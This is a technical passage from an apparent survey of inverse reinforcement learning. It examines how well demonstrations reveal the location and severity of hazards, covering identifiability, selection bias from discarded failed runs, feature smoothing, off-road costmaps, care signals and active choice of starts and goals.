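These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough in the last row. For small contrasts, halving the contrast roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

On this map, a more consistent expert is less informative. With β = 3, the expert crosses in 99.8% of runs at a contrast of 0 and in 98.9% at 0.5, and telling the two apart takes about 470 runs. A perfect expert would always cross in both cases, so its runs could not distinguish them. But if both routes are equally long, so that they differ only in the hazard, the same distinction takes only about 17 runs with β = 3 and about 130 with β = 1. Changing the map can therefore greatly reduce the number of runs needed to detect a mild hazard.

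All of this assumes that the learner knows β. The crossing rate depends only on β × (2 − c), so a rate of 0.818 fits an expert with β = 1 and a contrast of 0.5 just as well as a less consistent expert with β = 0.75 who sees no hazard. No number of runs on this map can distinguish the two. On a second map with a detour loss of 4, the first expert would cross in 97.1% of runs and the second in 95.3%, so a large enough sample from both maps would tell them apart.

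### Severity soon stops affecting behaviour

The expert avoids a severe hazard almost every time, so a few runs are enough to show that it is bad, but they reveal little about how bad. Suppose the learner sees 100 runs on the same map, again with β = 1, and all of them avoid the hazard.

| Contrast | Chance that all 100 runs go round |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0003% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 10 | 97% |
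| 100 | almost 100% |

The runs effectively rule out a contrast of 4. They favour 10 over 6 by about 6 to 1, but 100 over 10 by only 1.03 to 1, so a learner that started with equal odds on 10 and 100 would still give them nearly equal odds.

Collecting more of the same data is a very slow way to fix this. To favour 100 over 10 at odds of 20 to 1, the learner needs about 9,000 runs without a crossing, and to favour 100 over 20 at the same odds, it needs about 200 million. Each extra unit of contrast multiplies the number of runs needed by e, or about 2.7, because the chance of a crossing falls by the same factor.

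We cannot distinguish a contrast of 10 from one of 100 using 100 safe runs. This hardly matters on the map where the expert gave the demonstrations, because the planner goes round the hazard at any contrast above 2. But it matters when the agent can slip, as in the earlier example, where the chance of slipping is 5% and the planner keeps away from the edge only if the contrast is above 20.

The value the learner returns then depends more on the penalty, or on the range of rewards the user allows, than on the data. With the quadratic penalty from the table above and a total penalty of 1, 100 runs that avoid the hazard give a contrast of 4.95 whether the true value is 10 or 100. Bayesian IRL would instead return a spread of values, and its upper end would depend on the range of rewards the user allowed at the start.

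### What unlimited data could settle

If we assume only that the expert is optimal, even unlimited demonstrations do not determine the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere also fits them. People sometimes conclude from this that behaviour can never determine a reward.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is too pessimistic if the maximum-entropy model of the expert is right. Under that model, a zero reward makes all routes equally likely, which contradicts an expert going round a hazard in 95% of runs. The paper calls a reward weakly identifiable if unlimited demonstrations determine the total reward of every route from a given start, up to a shared constant. It calls the reward strongly identifiable if they also determine the reward of every individual state and action, again up to a constant.

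The paper proves weak identifiability for any deterministic environment with a single starting state. The map with two routes illustrates why. If the expert crosses in 81.8% of runs, the log-odds of crossing are ln(0.818 ÷ 0.182) = 1.5. With β = 1, the direct route is therefore better by 1.5. If the detour loss is 2, the contrast must be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If β is unknown, the learner can recover only the product described above.

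Learning the reward of each cell takes more information than learning the total reward of each route. Each route gives one equation, in which the rewards of its states and actions add up to the route's total, so the learner can solve for the individual rewards only if there are enough different routes. Suppose a one-way door is the only way into a hazard, and no run ends in the doorway. Every route includes both the doorway and the hazard, or neither. If the true rewards are −10 for the hazard and 0 for the doorway, rewards of −5 for each fit the demonstrations equally well. The planner behaves the same either way on this map, but on a new map where the hazard has a second entrance, a learner using −5 would underestimate the danger by half.

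Random outcomes can hide a reward altogether. In a counterexample by Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state is worth 10 more than the rest. The expert can't make reaching that state more likely, so it acts at random, just as it would if all states were equally valuable. The same is true if the state is a hazard worth 10 less, so demonstrations can't reveal a danger that is equally likely whatever the expert does. The paper leaves a fuller account of random environments to future work, so its theorem does not cover Zhou and Li's grid, where 20% of moves were random.

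Even where the guarantee applies, it holds only in the limit and doesn't establish how quickly a finite sample approaches that limit. Hanslope and Aitchison used this paper's method as their baseline because of the guarantee. After 10,000 runs, the method had found a cliff but greatly underestimated how bad falling off would be.

### Keep every reward that fits

Because many rewards fit the same demonstrations, some researchers keep all of them instead of choosing one. This idea dates from the start of the field, when Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Recent work calls this the feasible reward set. It is useful for studying hazards because it separates what the demonstrations establish from what the fitting method adds.

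Safe runs can raise the lower limit on a hazard's contrast, but they can never set an upper limit. Suppose an optimal expert goes round a hazard when the detour loss is 2. The feasible set then contains every contrast of 2 or more, and ten thousand more runs on the same map would not change it. If the expert also goes round on a map where the detour loss is 6, the set shrinks to contrasts of 6 or more.

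*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several imperfect demonstrators. The user declares how far each one may fall short of the optimum, and the learner rules out any reward under which a demonstrator would have fallen further short. Suppose someone crosses the hazard on the map with a detour loss of 6, and the user is sure that this person is never more than 4 worse than optimal. Crossing is worse than going round by the contrast minus 6, so the contrast can be at most 10. This demonstrator, who entered the hazard, has given the set an upper limit, and it now runs from 6 to 10.

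That limit is reliable only if the declaration is true. If the true contrast is 100, the crossing was 94 worse than optimal, and declaring 4 rules out the true contrast. The paper assumes that the declared limits never rule out the true value, and suggests treating them as adjustable settings when nobody knows them.

The same authors prove that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if it is close enough to optimal and spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody has visited yet. Specifically, its declared shortfall must be less than the share of discounted time it spends on new pairs divided by the number of pairs already visited. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 5% of its discounted time on new ones, the shortfall must be below 0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.0005. The rewards of all pairs add up to 1 in this framework, so the average reward on a 64-cell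 grid with five actions is about 0.003, and the new demonstrator must be very close to optimal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a worse demonstrator may still shrink the set. Safe runs can meet the condition only by visiting new pairs elsewhere on the map, because they never step into the hazard.

The experiments support the value of coverage. They used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and contributed 100 runs of 40 steps. The researchers scored the truly optimal policy under the learned reward and measured how far it fell short of the highest achievable score.

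| Method | Shortfall with 1 demonstrator | Shortfall with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |

Maximum-entropy IRL, which fitted a single reward to the pooled runs, barely improved with twenty times as much data. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues note that likelihood-based methods tend to give a higher reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it isn't optimal. But the grid had no hazards, and finding a shortcut that one demonstrator uses is easier than finding a hazard that none of them touches.

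A planner still needs a single reward from the set, which may include a constant reward. The 2026 paper offers two ways to avoid a useless choice. One is to maximise the difference in return between the demonstrators and a policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random. The other is to require that actions nobody took be rated strictly worse than the best available action. The second would help with an unvisited hazard, but it would also penalise every safe action missing from the recordings.

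The paper also cites Lazzati and Metelli (2025), who select a central reward from the set. For a hazard, the centre depends heavily on the largest reward the user allows. If the demonstrations establish a contrast of at least 6 and the user caps it at 20, the midpoint is 13. With the same demonstrations and a cap of 100, the midpoint is 53.

### When only the successful runs are recorded

All the calculations so far assume that the recorded runs are typical of the expert. Zhou and Li point out that human experts tend to perform only successful demonstrations, partly because a failure can do permanent damage, such as wrecking a vehicle. Their grid example has a similar problem because it uses 10,000 safe demonstrations from an expert whose entry probability was 24.6%. If the runs were full-length and independent, the probability that all 10,000 would be safe by chance is 0.754 to the power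 10,000, or about 1 in 10¹²²⁶. Collecting 10,000 safe runs from this expert would mean recording about 13,260 and discarding 3,260.

Shorter runs probably don't explain it either, because even the shortest route across the grid takes 14 moves. If the expert's risk was the same at every step, a 14-step run would have a 6% chance of going wrong, and 10,000 safe runs in a row would be practically impossible. The risk might have come almost entirely after the expert reached the goal, but the paper doesn't say so. It describes the demonstrations as the result of following the expert's policy and doesn't mention selecting among them.

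The most direct effect is on the estimate of the expert's own risk. With no failures in 10,000 runs, a standard calculation puts the probability of entering the hazard below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The true probability was more than 800 times that bound.

The effect of deleting failed runs on the learned reward depends on how the failures happened. If the expert sometimes entered the hazard on purpose, deleting those runs makes the hazard look worse than the expert thinks it is, as on the six-cell grid with the mild true reward.

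So leaving out failures doesn't by itself explain why a learner would miss a hazard. For a method that matches feature totals, a hazard total of zero is the strongest evidence against the hazard that demonstrations can provide. In the margin example, the expert's total was 0 and the hazard weight was −0.05. Putting failures back so that the total rises to 0.5 weakens the weight to −0.04. Zhou and Li suggest that a lack of negative examples can leave the learner unaware of unsafe states, and failures do help when the learner knows that they are failures. Zhou and Li describe a 2016 method that looks for a policy close to the successful runs and far from the failed ones, but they object that it needs many failed runs, which can be very costly.

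Leaving out accidents is more dangerous. Suppose an expert chooses between a path along the edge of a hazard, with a 25% chance of slipping in, and a wider path with 2 less reward. With a contrast of 8 and β = 1, the two paths are equally good, and the expert picks each in half of 1,000 runs. Of the 500 runs along the edge, 125 end in the hazard. If the collector deletes those, 375 of the remaining 875 runs, or 43%, follow the edge. A learner given the slip probability will infer a contrast of about 9.2 from these choices, which is close to the true value of 8.

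But suppose the learner also has to estimate the slip probability from the recordings. They show 375 runs along the edge and no slips, so it estimates zero. The hazard's contrast is then multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the calculation. The learner can explain the wide runs only by giving the edge path a penalty, here about 2.3. It has learned that the expert slightly dislikes the edge, but nothing about what lies beyond it. On a new map where the wide path's reward is 3 lower than the edge path's, instead of 2 lower, before counting any penalty or slips, the planner will take the edge. The expert usually would too, because the true expected loss from slipping is still only 2. But if the new edge is twice as slippery, the planner will still take it even though the expert usually wouldn't.

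Hong and colleagues studied how much a wrong model of the demonstrator matters in general. They built cases in which a tiny change to the demonstrator's behaviour, made at exactly the recorded actions, causes a huge error in the learned reward, though they consider such cases unlikely in practice. They also proved a more hopeful result, that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour.

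For a single choice between two routes, deleting every crossing creates a gap of −ln(share of runs kept). On the map with a detour loss of 2, the collector keeps 18% of the runs at a contrast of 0.5, and the gap is 1.7. At a contrast of 10, the collector keeps nearly all of them, and the gap is 0.0003. Selection therefore distorts the estimate most for mild hazards. However, the theorem is little help for severe hazards, because it requires the fit to worsen at some minimum rate as the reward moves away from its best value. On this map, the curvature that measures this rate falls from 0.25 at a contrast of 2 to 0.0003 at a contrast of 10. The same loss of information makes contrasts of 10 and 100 so hard to tell apart.

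A collector can avoid much of this damage by recording how many runs were discarded and why each one was. On Zhou and Li's grid, noting that 3,260 of 13,260 runs entered an unsafe cell would have been enough to recover the expert's 24.6% rate of entering one.

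## How features and smoothing shrink the contrast of a small hazard

A complete record, failed runs included, is no help if the learner describes the hazard in the same terms as the safe cells around it. The previous section avoided this problem by giving the hazard its own feature or reward. Without one, the features limit what the learner can express. With a linear reward, the difference between two cells a and b is

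R(a) − R(b) = w·(f(a) − f(b))

The contrast therefore can't exceed the length of w times the distance between the two feature vectors. Larger weights raise this limit, but they also scale up every other reward on the map, including the detour loss.

### Two cells with the same features

If a hazard and an ordinary cell have identical features, their rewards are equal whatever the weights are. This is called feature aliasing, and more demonstrations can't fix it. A neural network has the same limit, unless it also takes in the surrounding cells and those differ. *How Does It Feel?* (Guaman Castro, Triest et al., 2022) gives an example from off-road driving. A map that records only whether something tall occupies a cell makes concrete, sand and mud look equally passable, and rocks, grass and bushes look equally impassable.

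Aliasing can leave a trace in the fit. Suppose that on the six-cell grid the learner has one feature for the goal and one for all other cells, including the hazard. Let g be the goal's reward and w the reward of every other cell. The totals for three policies are:

| Policy | Non-goal cells | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| along the top row (the expert) | 3.439 | 0.656 |
| straight through the hazard | 1.9 | 0.81 |
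| stay at the start for ever | 10 | 0 |

The expert's route beats the straight one only if g is less than 10w, and it beats staying put only if g is more than 10w. No reward satisfies both conditions, so the learner can at best make all three policies tie. More data won't reveal the hazard's reward, but it will make this misfit harder to dismiss as noise, and the user can tell from the misfit that a feature is missing. If the hazard was never in the expert's way, the data won't show this misfit.

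### Smoothing a hazard

More often, the features of neighbouring cells differ only slightly because they change gradually across the map. The effect is like blurring a picture. Suppose a single hazard cell has a reward of −10, all other cells have a reward of 0, and each step adds a further −1. Blurring replaces each cell's reward with a weighted average of the cells around it. Here the weights follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 cells, so they fall with distance d as exp(−d²/(2σ²)).

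In the average for the hazard cell, the −10 has a weight of about 1 ÷ (2πσ²), or 0.071, so the smoothed reward there is −0.71. In the average for the cell next door, that weight is multiplied by exp(−1 ÷ 4.5), or 0.80, so the smoothed reward is −0.57. Smoothing has reduced the contrast between the two cells from 10 to 0.14.

Larger hazards keep much more of their contrast, because most of the cells in the average are also hazardous:

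| Size of hazard | Reward at its centre | Reward just outside its edge | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | −0.71 | −0.57 | 0.14 |
| 3 × 3 | −4.8 | −2.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 × 5 | −8.3 | −3.3 | 5.0 |

Size can matter more than severity. A 5 × 5 hazard worth −3 per cell would keep a contrast of 1.5, about ten times that of the single cell worth −10. The single cell would have to be worth about −350 to match the contrast in the last row.

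Smoothing also makes the safe cells look worse, which affects the choice of route. With the original reward, stepping around the single cell takes two extra steps and avoids a penalty of 10. With the smoothed reward, the same detour replaces one cell worth −0.71 with three cells worth −0.45, −0.57 and −0.45, for a total of −1.47, so going round is worse than going straight even before counting the extra steps. A wider detour is also worse than going straight, because passing three rows away takes six extra steps and avoids a penalty of only 2.3. For the 5 × 5 hazard, moving from the middle row to the row just outside also takes six extra steps, but it avoids a penalty of about 27, so the planner goes round.

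A learner can't undo this by raising the weight. To restore a contrast of 10, it would have to multiply the smoothed reward by 71, which would put the hazard at −50 and the safe cells beside it at −40. Demonstrations in which the expert walks past the hazard would contradict that reward.

Several common design choices in IRL have an effect similar to blurring the true reward. Guaman Castro and colleagues trained a network to predict how much an off-road vehicle would shake on a 2 × 2 m patch of ground, using motion-sensor readings rather than IRL. To build a map, they applied the network to patches 0.2 m apart and interpolated the results. Two adjacent patches share 90% of their area, so the network gets nearly the same input for both. The patch size is reasonable because it roughly matches the vehicle's footprint, but it blurs the position of a small obstacle. Guaman Castro and colleagues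 also note that simple networks tend to favour slowly varying functions, which is another source of smoothing.

### The features on the 8 × 8 grid

The learner in Zhou and Li's 8 × 8 grid could express the danger at the lowest-reward cells, even though it had only four features for 64 cells. Two of the four features peak at those cells, so a negative weight on either one lowers the reward most at one of the worst cells.

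How sharply it could do so depends on the width of the bumps, which Zhou and Li don't give in their description of the grid. If a bump has the Gaussian form above and a weight of −1, the contrast between its centre and the next cell is 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (2σ²)). That is 0.86 for a σ of 0.5 cells, 0.20 for 1.5 and 0.05 for 3. A bump is also the same in every direction, so it lowers the reward of a safe cell and an unsafe cell equally if they are the same distance from its centre.

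When Zhou and Li added computed examples of failure in the same paper, the learned reward gave low values to the unsafe cells, and the entry probability fell from 82.6% to 19.0%. This is the best evidence that the features were adequate, so missing features alone can't explain the original failure.

They are a more plausible part of the explanation for the cart-pole result. The learner there had 30 bumps, centred on states spread evenly over the state space. A cart-pole state has four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole), so 30 bumps amount to only about 2.3 per dimension. The unsafe states lie in just two corners of that space.

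### Rarely visited terrain gets few updates

Off-road vehicles face the same problem on a larger scale. The vehicle builds a grid map of the ground, often from LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances), and a neural network gives each cell a reward. Maximum-entropy IRL learns from the difference between how often the expert visits each cell and how often the model predicts it will be visited, so a cell that neither the expert nor the model's predicted routes cross adds nothing to training. A map 100 m square with 0.4 m cells has 62,500 cells, and a 50 m drive crosses about 125 of them, or 0.2%. The predicted routes cross some others, but most of the map provides no signal.

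The network still gives every cell a cost, because all cells share its parameters. For a linear reward, one training step changes the reward of a cell h in proportion to

Σ f(h)·f(s) × (D_E(s) − D_M(s))

where the sum runs over all cells s, D_E(s) is the expert's number of visits and D_M(s) is the model's. Suppose the expert visits road cells 5 times more than the model predicts and pits 2 times less, and all feature vectors have length 1. If road and pits have nothing in common, so that f(road)·f(pit) = 0, the road's reward rises by 5 units and the pits' falls by 2. The contrast grows by 7. If they look alike, with f(road)·f(pit) = 0.9, the road's reward rises by 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 and the pits' reward also rises, by 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The contrast grows by only 0.7, a tenth as much, and the pits have become more attractive although the expert avoided them.

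Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, report that in 2017 Wulfmeier's team found poor costs for unfamiliar terrain and traced them to the small number of updates in rarely explored areas. Lee's team responded in 2022 by pushing the cost of unvisited states towards zero. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers this suitable for highways, which have little dense static detail to represent. For small hazards, pushing costs towards zero carries the same risk as the penalty on large rewards in the previous section. If the road has a cost above zero, an unvisited pit even gets a lower cost than the road.

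### Pits on a dirt road

The clearest experiment on small off-road hazards is by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019), who studied negative obstacles, meaning pits and holes, in *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*. Their maps had 100 × 100 cells, each 0.25 m wide, and the only feature of a cell was the height of the highest LiDAR point in it. They trained four cost maps, each on 320 scenes of a different expert behaviour. The first two behaviours came from real drives. For the other two, they drew artificial paths across the pits, as if a tougher vehicle had driven them.

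| Expert's behaviour in training | Result for pits | Distance from expert's path | Same, for an older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives normally on flat, straight roads | planner drives across them | 4.27 | 6.88 |
| avoids pits | cost above that of the road; planner goes round | 4.20 | 7.22 |
| crosses pits only if they block the way | cost below that of the road | 4.67 | 5.14 |
| crosses every pit on the road | lowest cost of the four | 2.26 | 9.36 |

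The distance is the Hausdorff distance (the largest gap between a point on one path and the nearest point on the other), averaged over sampled paths. The older method does not account for the vehicle's limited ability to turn.

All four maps gave trees and bushes a high cost, including the one from flat roads. The input was the same in all four cases, so the feature evidently contained enough information to pick out these pits. The flat-road data did not train the network to give them a high cost. The result for pits is less precise than the table may make it look, because Zhu and colleagues show the crossings in example scenes and don't count them. The distances can't replace a count, because they compare whole paths, and a path that clips the edge of a pit can stay very close to one that just misses it.

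### Unfamiliar obstacles and disagreement between networks

A network can also be confidently wrong about terrain that was rare in its training data. In 2023, Triest and colleagues tried to detect such cases by training 16 networks and comparing their costs. They combined the 16 values for each cell using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst part of a distribution. If 12 networks gave a cell a cost of 1 and four gave it 9, the mean would be 3, but the average of the worst quarter would be 9.

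Their map had 0.5 m cells, each with 12 features such as slope, roughness and the lowest, mean and highest points. On a 1.6 km course, a safety driver intervened 7 times with a baseline that treated tall terrain as blocked, 3 times with the mean of the learned costs, and 4 times with each of two CVaR settings, one cautious and one deliberately bold. Caution therefore didn't reduce interventions in this test, although a difference of one means little with so few events. The cautious setting did make the vehicle avoid patches of moderately tall grass and drive 1,592 m instead of 1,498 m.

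The same study suggests that a more flexible function can't make up for weak features. Paths from a linear function of the 12 features had an average distance of 1.85 from the expert's, compared with 1.79 for the best network and 3.22 for the baseline. If a pit and a road have identical inputs, each network gives them the same cost, so no CVaR setting can distinguish them.

The newest result is more encouraging. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained a single network on about four hours of driving to predict a distribution of costs for each 0.4 m cell. Its inputs include features from large pre-trained vision models, and it also learns to fill in parts of the map that the sensors haven't yet covered. They then drove a 1.4 km course where the trail had traffic cones on it, which had not appeared in training.

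| Cost map | Collisions | Interventions, including collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned, average cost | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| learned, with CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 |
| hand-designed formula on predicted terrain | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |
| learned, without filling in the map | 1 | 4 | 4.33 |

With the average cost, the vehicle planned a path through the cones. The hand-designed formula barely distinguished the cones from the tall vegetation beside the trail. CVaR gave the cones a high enough cost that the vehicle drove around them through the grass, and its average speed was 6% lower. A low average can therefore hide high costs in the tail of the distribution, and taking the tail into account can be enough for the vehicle to avoid the hazard. But this result comes from one course with a handful of collisions, and the method works only if a hazard looks unusual enough for the network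 to be uncertain about it.

*CRESTE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) found that rich features aren't sufficient by themselves. It compared two versions of a system on a small robot in parks, shopping areas and residential streets. Both used the same features from pre-trained vision models. One learned only from three hours of expert driving. The other also used bad paths, which a person picked out from computer-generated alternatives to the expert's route. Adding the bad paths cut interventions by 70% in familiar places and 69% in new ones. Bad paths supply the missing training signal because the cells on them count as places to avoid even if neither the expert nor the model goes there. However, a separate obstacle-avoidance module was running in all these tests, so the figures also reflect preferences such as staying on the pavement.

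### Ways to sharpen the contrast, and their costs

A finer grid is the most direct remedy. Suppose a pit is 20 cm square and 50 cm deep, and the laser reaches the bottom. The pit lowers the mean height of a 50 cm cell by 8 cm, and that of a 25 cm cell by 32 cm. But the highest point stays the same at both sizes because the cell also contains the rim, so this pit would be invisible on a map like Zhu and colleagues'. Halving the cell width also quadruples the number of cells, while a drive crosses only about twice as many, so the share of the map with direct evidence about halves. Each cell contains about a quarter as many laser points.

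Recording each cell's lowest point would reveal the pit's full depth at either cell size, but a single stray reading could then create a false pit. If this happened in 0.1% of cells, a map with 25,600 cells would contain about 26 false pits. With cells half as wide and the same error rate per cell, there would be about 102.

Reducing the Gaussian kernel's standard deviation from 1.5 cells to 0.5 raises the contrast between a single hazard cell and its neighbour from 0.14 to 5.35, with the hazard at −6.19 and the neighbour at −0.84. But covering a flat map with kernels a third as wide takes 9 times as many. In the four dimensions of cart-pole, it would take 81 times as many, or 2,430 instead of 30, and each extra weight must be learned from data. Narrow kernels also require accurate positions. If the map is off by one cell, the −6.19 falls on a safe cell and the hazard gets −0.84.

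A feature for the hazard itself removes the aliasing if the designer knows what to look for and has a reliable detector. Suppose a map has 10,000 cells, four of them hazardous, and a detector finds 90% of hazards but also marks 1% of ordinary cells. On average, it marks about 100 safe cells and 3.6 hazards. If the true reward is −10 for a hazard and 0 for an ordinary cell, the average true reward of a marked cell is only about −0.35. The false alarms block safe routes and also weaken the learned penalty, because the expert keeps driving over marked cells without harm.

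Semantic labels such as "mud", "gravel" or "bush" distinguish terrain types that have the same shape. Producing them requires either annotated images or a pre-trained model, and a fixed list of labels has no entry for a hazard that nobody anticipated. Vision-language models can supply danger labels without such a list, as described in the next section.

Getting the missing information sometimes requires a different sensor. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) reports that quarries are hard to detect from a vehicle but easy to identify in LiDAR data taken from above, and its cost map kept the planned routes away from them. The map also overestimated the cost of terrain where grass turned into brush and along the edges of drainage channels, which made routes somewhat longer. The paper links these errors to a lack of training examples of unusual but passable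 terrain.

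## Recording signs of danger and planning for uncertainty

Better features can't add evidence that is missing from the demonstrations. If the expert always goes round a hazard, a hundred runs look much the same whether the hazard's contrast is 10 or 100. If no run went near the hazard, its reward could be almost anything. The user can then either collect more informative runs or plan as if the unknown ground might be dangerous.

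### Care keeps increasing with severity

Near danger, people slow down and move more carefully, as well as choosing a different route. Hanslope and Aitchison note that a young animal can learn to fear a predator from its parent's reaction, without ever seeing an attack. Similarly, a person operating a robot may slow it down when someone is nearby. Hanslope and Aitchison added this kind of signal to IRL by letting the expert give up some reward to be more careful.

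Suppose the expert chooses a level of care c for each move. Each unit of care costs k, and the move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), so every extra unit halves the chance of a slip. If a slip costs h on average, the expected cost of the move is

kc + h·2^(−c)

The best level is where the derivative, k − h·ln 2·2^(−c), equals zero:

2^c = h·ln 2 ÷ k

Doubling h doubles the right-hand side, so the expert adds exactly one unit of care. By contrast, once a hazard is bad enough to avoid, making it worse hardly changes the route.

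If care comes in whole units, the level the expert chooses also gives a range for h. Going from c − 1 to c saves h·2^(−c), which must be at least k, or the expert would not have paid for it. Going from c to c + 1 would save h·2^(−c−1), which must be at most k, or the expert would have paid for that too. So h lies between k·2^c and k·2^(c+1). With k = 1:

| Average cost of a slip, h | Best level of care | Chance of a slip | Range of h that fits this level |
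|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 12.5% | 8 to 16 |
| 100 | 6 | 1.6% | 64 to 128 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.2% | 512 to 1,024 |

A single careful move by a perfect expert can therefore distinguish a severity of 10 from one of 100. It also gives an upper limit on severity, which safe routes alone never do. The value of h is smaller than the hazard's penalty because a slip may land somewhere harmless. If slips go in four directions with equal probability and only one leads into the hazard, the penalty is about 4h.

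### The cliff experiment

Hanslope and Aitchison tested the idea in 2023 on a 4 × 6 grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Falling off ends the run with a very large negative reward, reaching the goal ends it with a medium positive reward, and every action gives a small negative reward.

Their baseline, the method of Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, had no carefulness signal and greatly underestimated the penalty for falling, even with 10,000 runs.

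They then gave the expert 14 levels of care, each with the success probability above and a penalty proportional to the level. The optimal policy took more care near the cliff and often moved away from it. They computed 100 runs of this policy, each starting in a random safe cell, and used a linear programme to learn a reward from them. The learned reward reflected how severe the cliff was.

For the human test, the researchers turned the grid into a game. The player starts with a score of 200 and moves with the arrow keys. Holding a key for longer makes the move more reliable but uses up more points. Because people don't play perfectly, the researchers replaced the linear programme with a loss function that penalises rewards under which the player's usual action is not the best one. Ten runs were enough to capture the severity of the cliff, although the learned rewards varied considerably.

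This is good evidence that a player's care indicates how severe a hazard is, but weaker evidence that the method would work on an ordinary task. The human player was one of the authors, who understood the game and its best policy. Besides lacking the care signal, the baseline differed from the other tests in that its moves never went astray and it used a different fitting method. The paper also gives no numerical error for the learned penalty.

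The reward cap of 1,000 is another concern. The linear programme widens the gap between the expert's action and the next-best one, and Hanslope and Aitchison set the penalty on large rewards to zero. If the expert uses a middle level of care, the upper limit derived above still limits the cliff's penalty. But if the expert uses the highest level, there is no more careful option to reject. Only the cap then limits the penalty, so the learner can return a very large number whatever the true value is. The cap also rules out any true penalty above 1,000.

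Errors in measuring care matter a great deal because severity grows exponentially with care. If a person is always two levels too careful, the learner will overestimate h by a factor of four, and more runs from the same person won't correct this. One could calibrate for this first by recording how much care the person takes near a hazard of known severity. Real tasks also have no care bar to read. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using the speed of a person's actions instead, but people also slow down when they are tired or unsure of the way. Finally, the signal exists only where the expert comes close enough to a hazard to need care. This happens often on a 24-cell grid with random starts, but the expert may never go near a hazard in a remote corner of a large map.

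### Choose starts and goals that force an answer

Choosing the task can also give better evidence. For example, a single run on a map with a longer detour can show whether a hazard's contrast is higher than earlier runs have established. The expert may cross the hazard, though, so it is better to run this test in a simulator.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automatically choose starts and goals for demonstrations to find the edge of an unknown obstacle. They assume that the demonstrator takes a locally optimal path and that the measure of path length and the laws of motion are known. If the path bends where no known rule requires it, the demonstrator must be touching the obstacle there. The bend also shows which way the edge faces.

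From these contact points, the method fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is narrow near the data and wide far from it. Each function describes one possible obstacle. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Draw several possible obstacles from the distribution.
2. On the edge of each one, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
3. Place a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them should press against that point.
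4. Ask for the demonstration, add its contact points to the data and fit the Gaussian process again.

The best placement of the start and goal depends on the obstacle's shape at the chosen point. If the obstacle bulges outwards there, the start and goal should lie on either side of the bulge. If it curves inwards, they should lie along the line that crosses the edge. Since the shape is unknown, the method tries both placements.

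Qiu and colleagues compared this method with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated unicycle and three obstacle shapes, their method correctly classified 99.6% to 100% of 2,500 random points as safe or unsafe, while random starts and goals gave 94.9% to 99.1%. For a simulated quadcopter, their method scored 99.2% and the random one 94.2%. The gain was smallest for a simple point-like vehicle and one of the same three shapes, where accuracy rose from 99.0% to 99.5%. They also report better results on a real robot arm with seven joints, but give no accuracy figures for it.

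Like average error, these percentages can look good even when the learner misses a small hazard. A learner that missed a hazard covering 5 of 2,500 points would still score 99.8%. The method also finds where an obstacle is without estimating how bad it would be to hit it.

The main safety advantage is that the demonstrator never has to break the constraint. However, the learner chooses start and goal points before it knows where the obstacle is. It usually requires only a 55% estimated probability that a point is safe, and only 30% for the start in one of the two placements. A wrong guess does no harm when the demonstrator is a solver in a simulation, but a human demonstrator needs to be able to refuse a start or goal that looks unsafe.

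### What failed runs add

Failed runs contain direct evidence about hazards. Zhou and Li describe a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues that uses both failed and successful runs.

Such evidence could have a large effect in the earlier maximum-entropy example, where a hazard far from the likely routes got a contrast of only 0.09 with a penalty of λ = 0.1. If the learner also lowered each cell's reward in proportion to its average number of visits in the failed runs, with a strength of 0.5, one failed run through the hazard would raise the contrast to about 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5.

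A failed run doesn't show which step caused the failure. If the run passed through four other cells that no successful run had used, the learner would penalise them as much as the hazard. A second failure that reaches the hazard from another side would help, because the hazard would still average one visit per failed run, while the cells on each approach would average only 0.5. Cells that successful runs also use are less of a problem, because the ordinary correction raises their reward again when the model visits them too rarely.

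How hard it is to collect failures depends on how often they happen and how much damage they do. An expert with the 24.6% entry probability in Zhou and Li's study fails about once every four runs, and the user only has to keep the records of those failures. If the expert fails once in a thousand runs, collecting a hundred failures takes about 100,000 runs. Zhou and Li's method avoids this difficulty by getting its failures from a model checker. A person can also mark bad paths on a map without driving them, as in the robot study by Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues.

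### Distances from videos and dangers from a language model

People know of many dangers that no demonstration shows, such as carrying water over a laptop. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of general knowledge with videos of safe behaviour. The system estimates how risky it is to hold one object at a given distance from another, and colours every pixel of an image by its risk.

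The score that the system calculates, called viability, is higher when the situation is safer:

viability = P(closer than d | safe, pair) × P(safe | pair)

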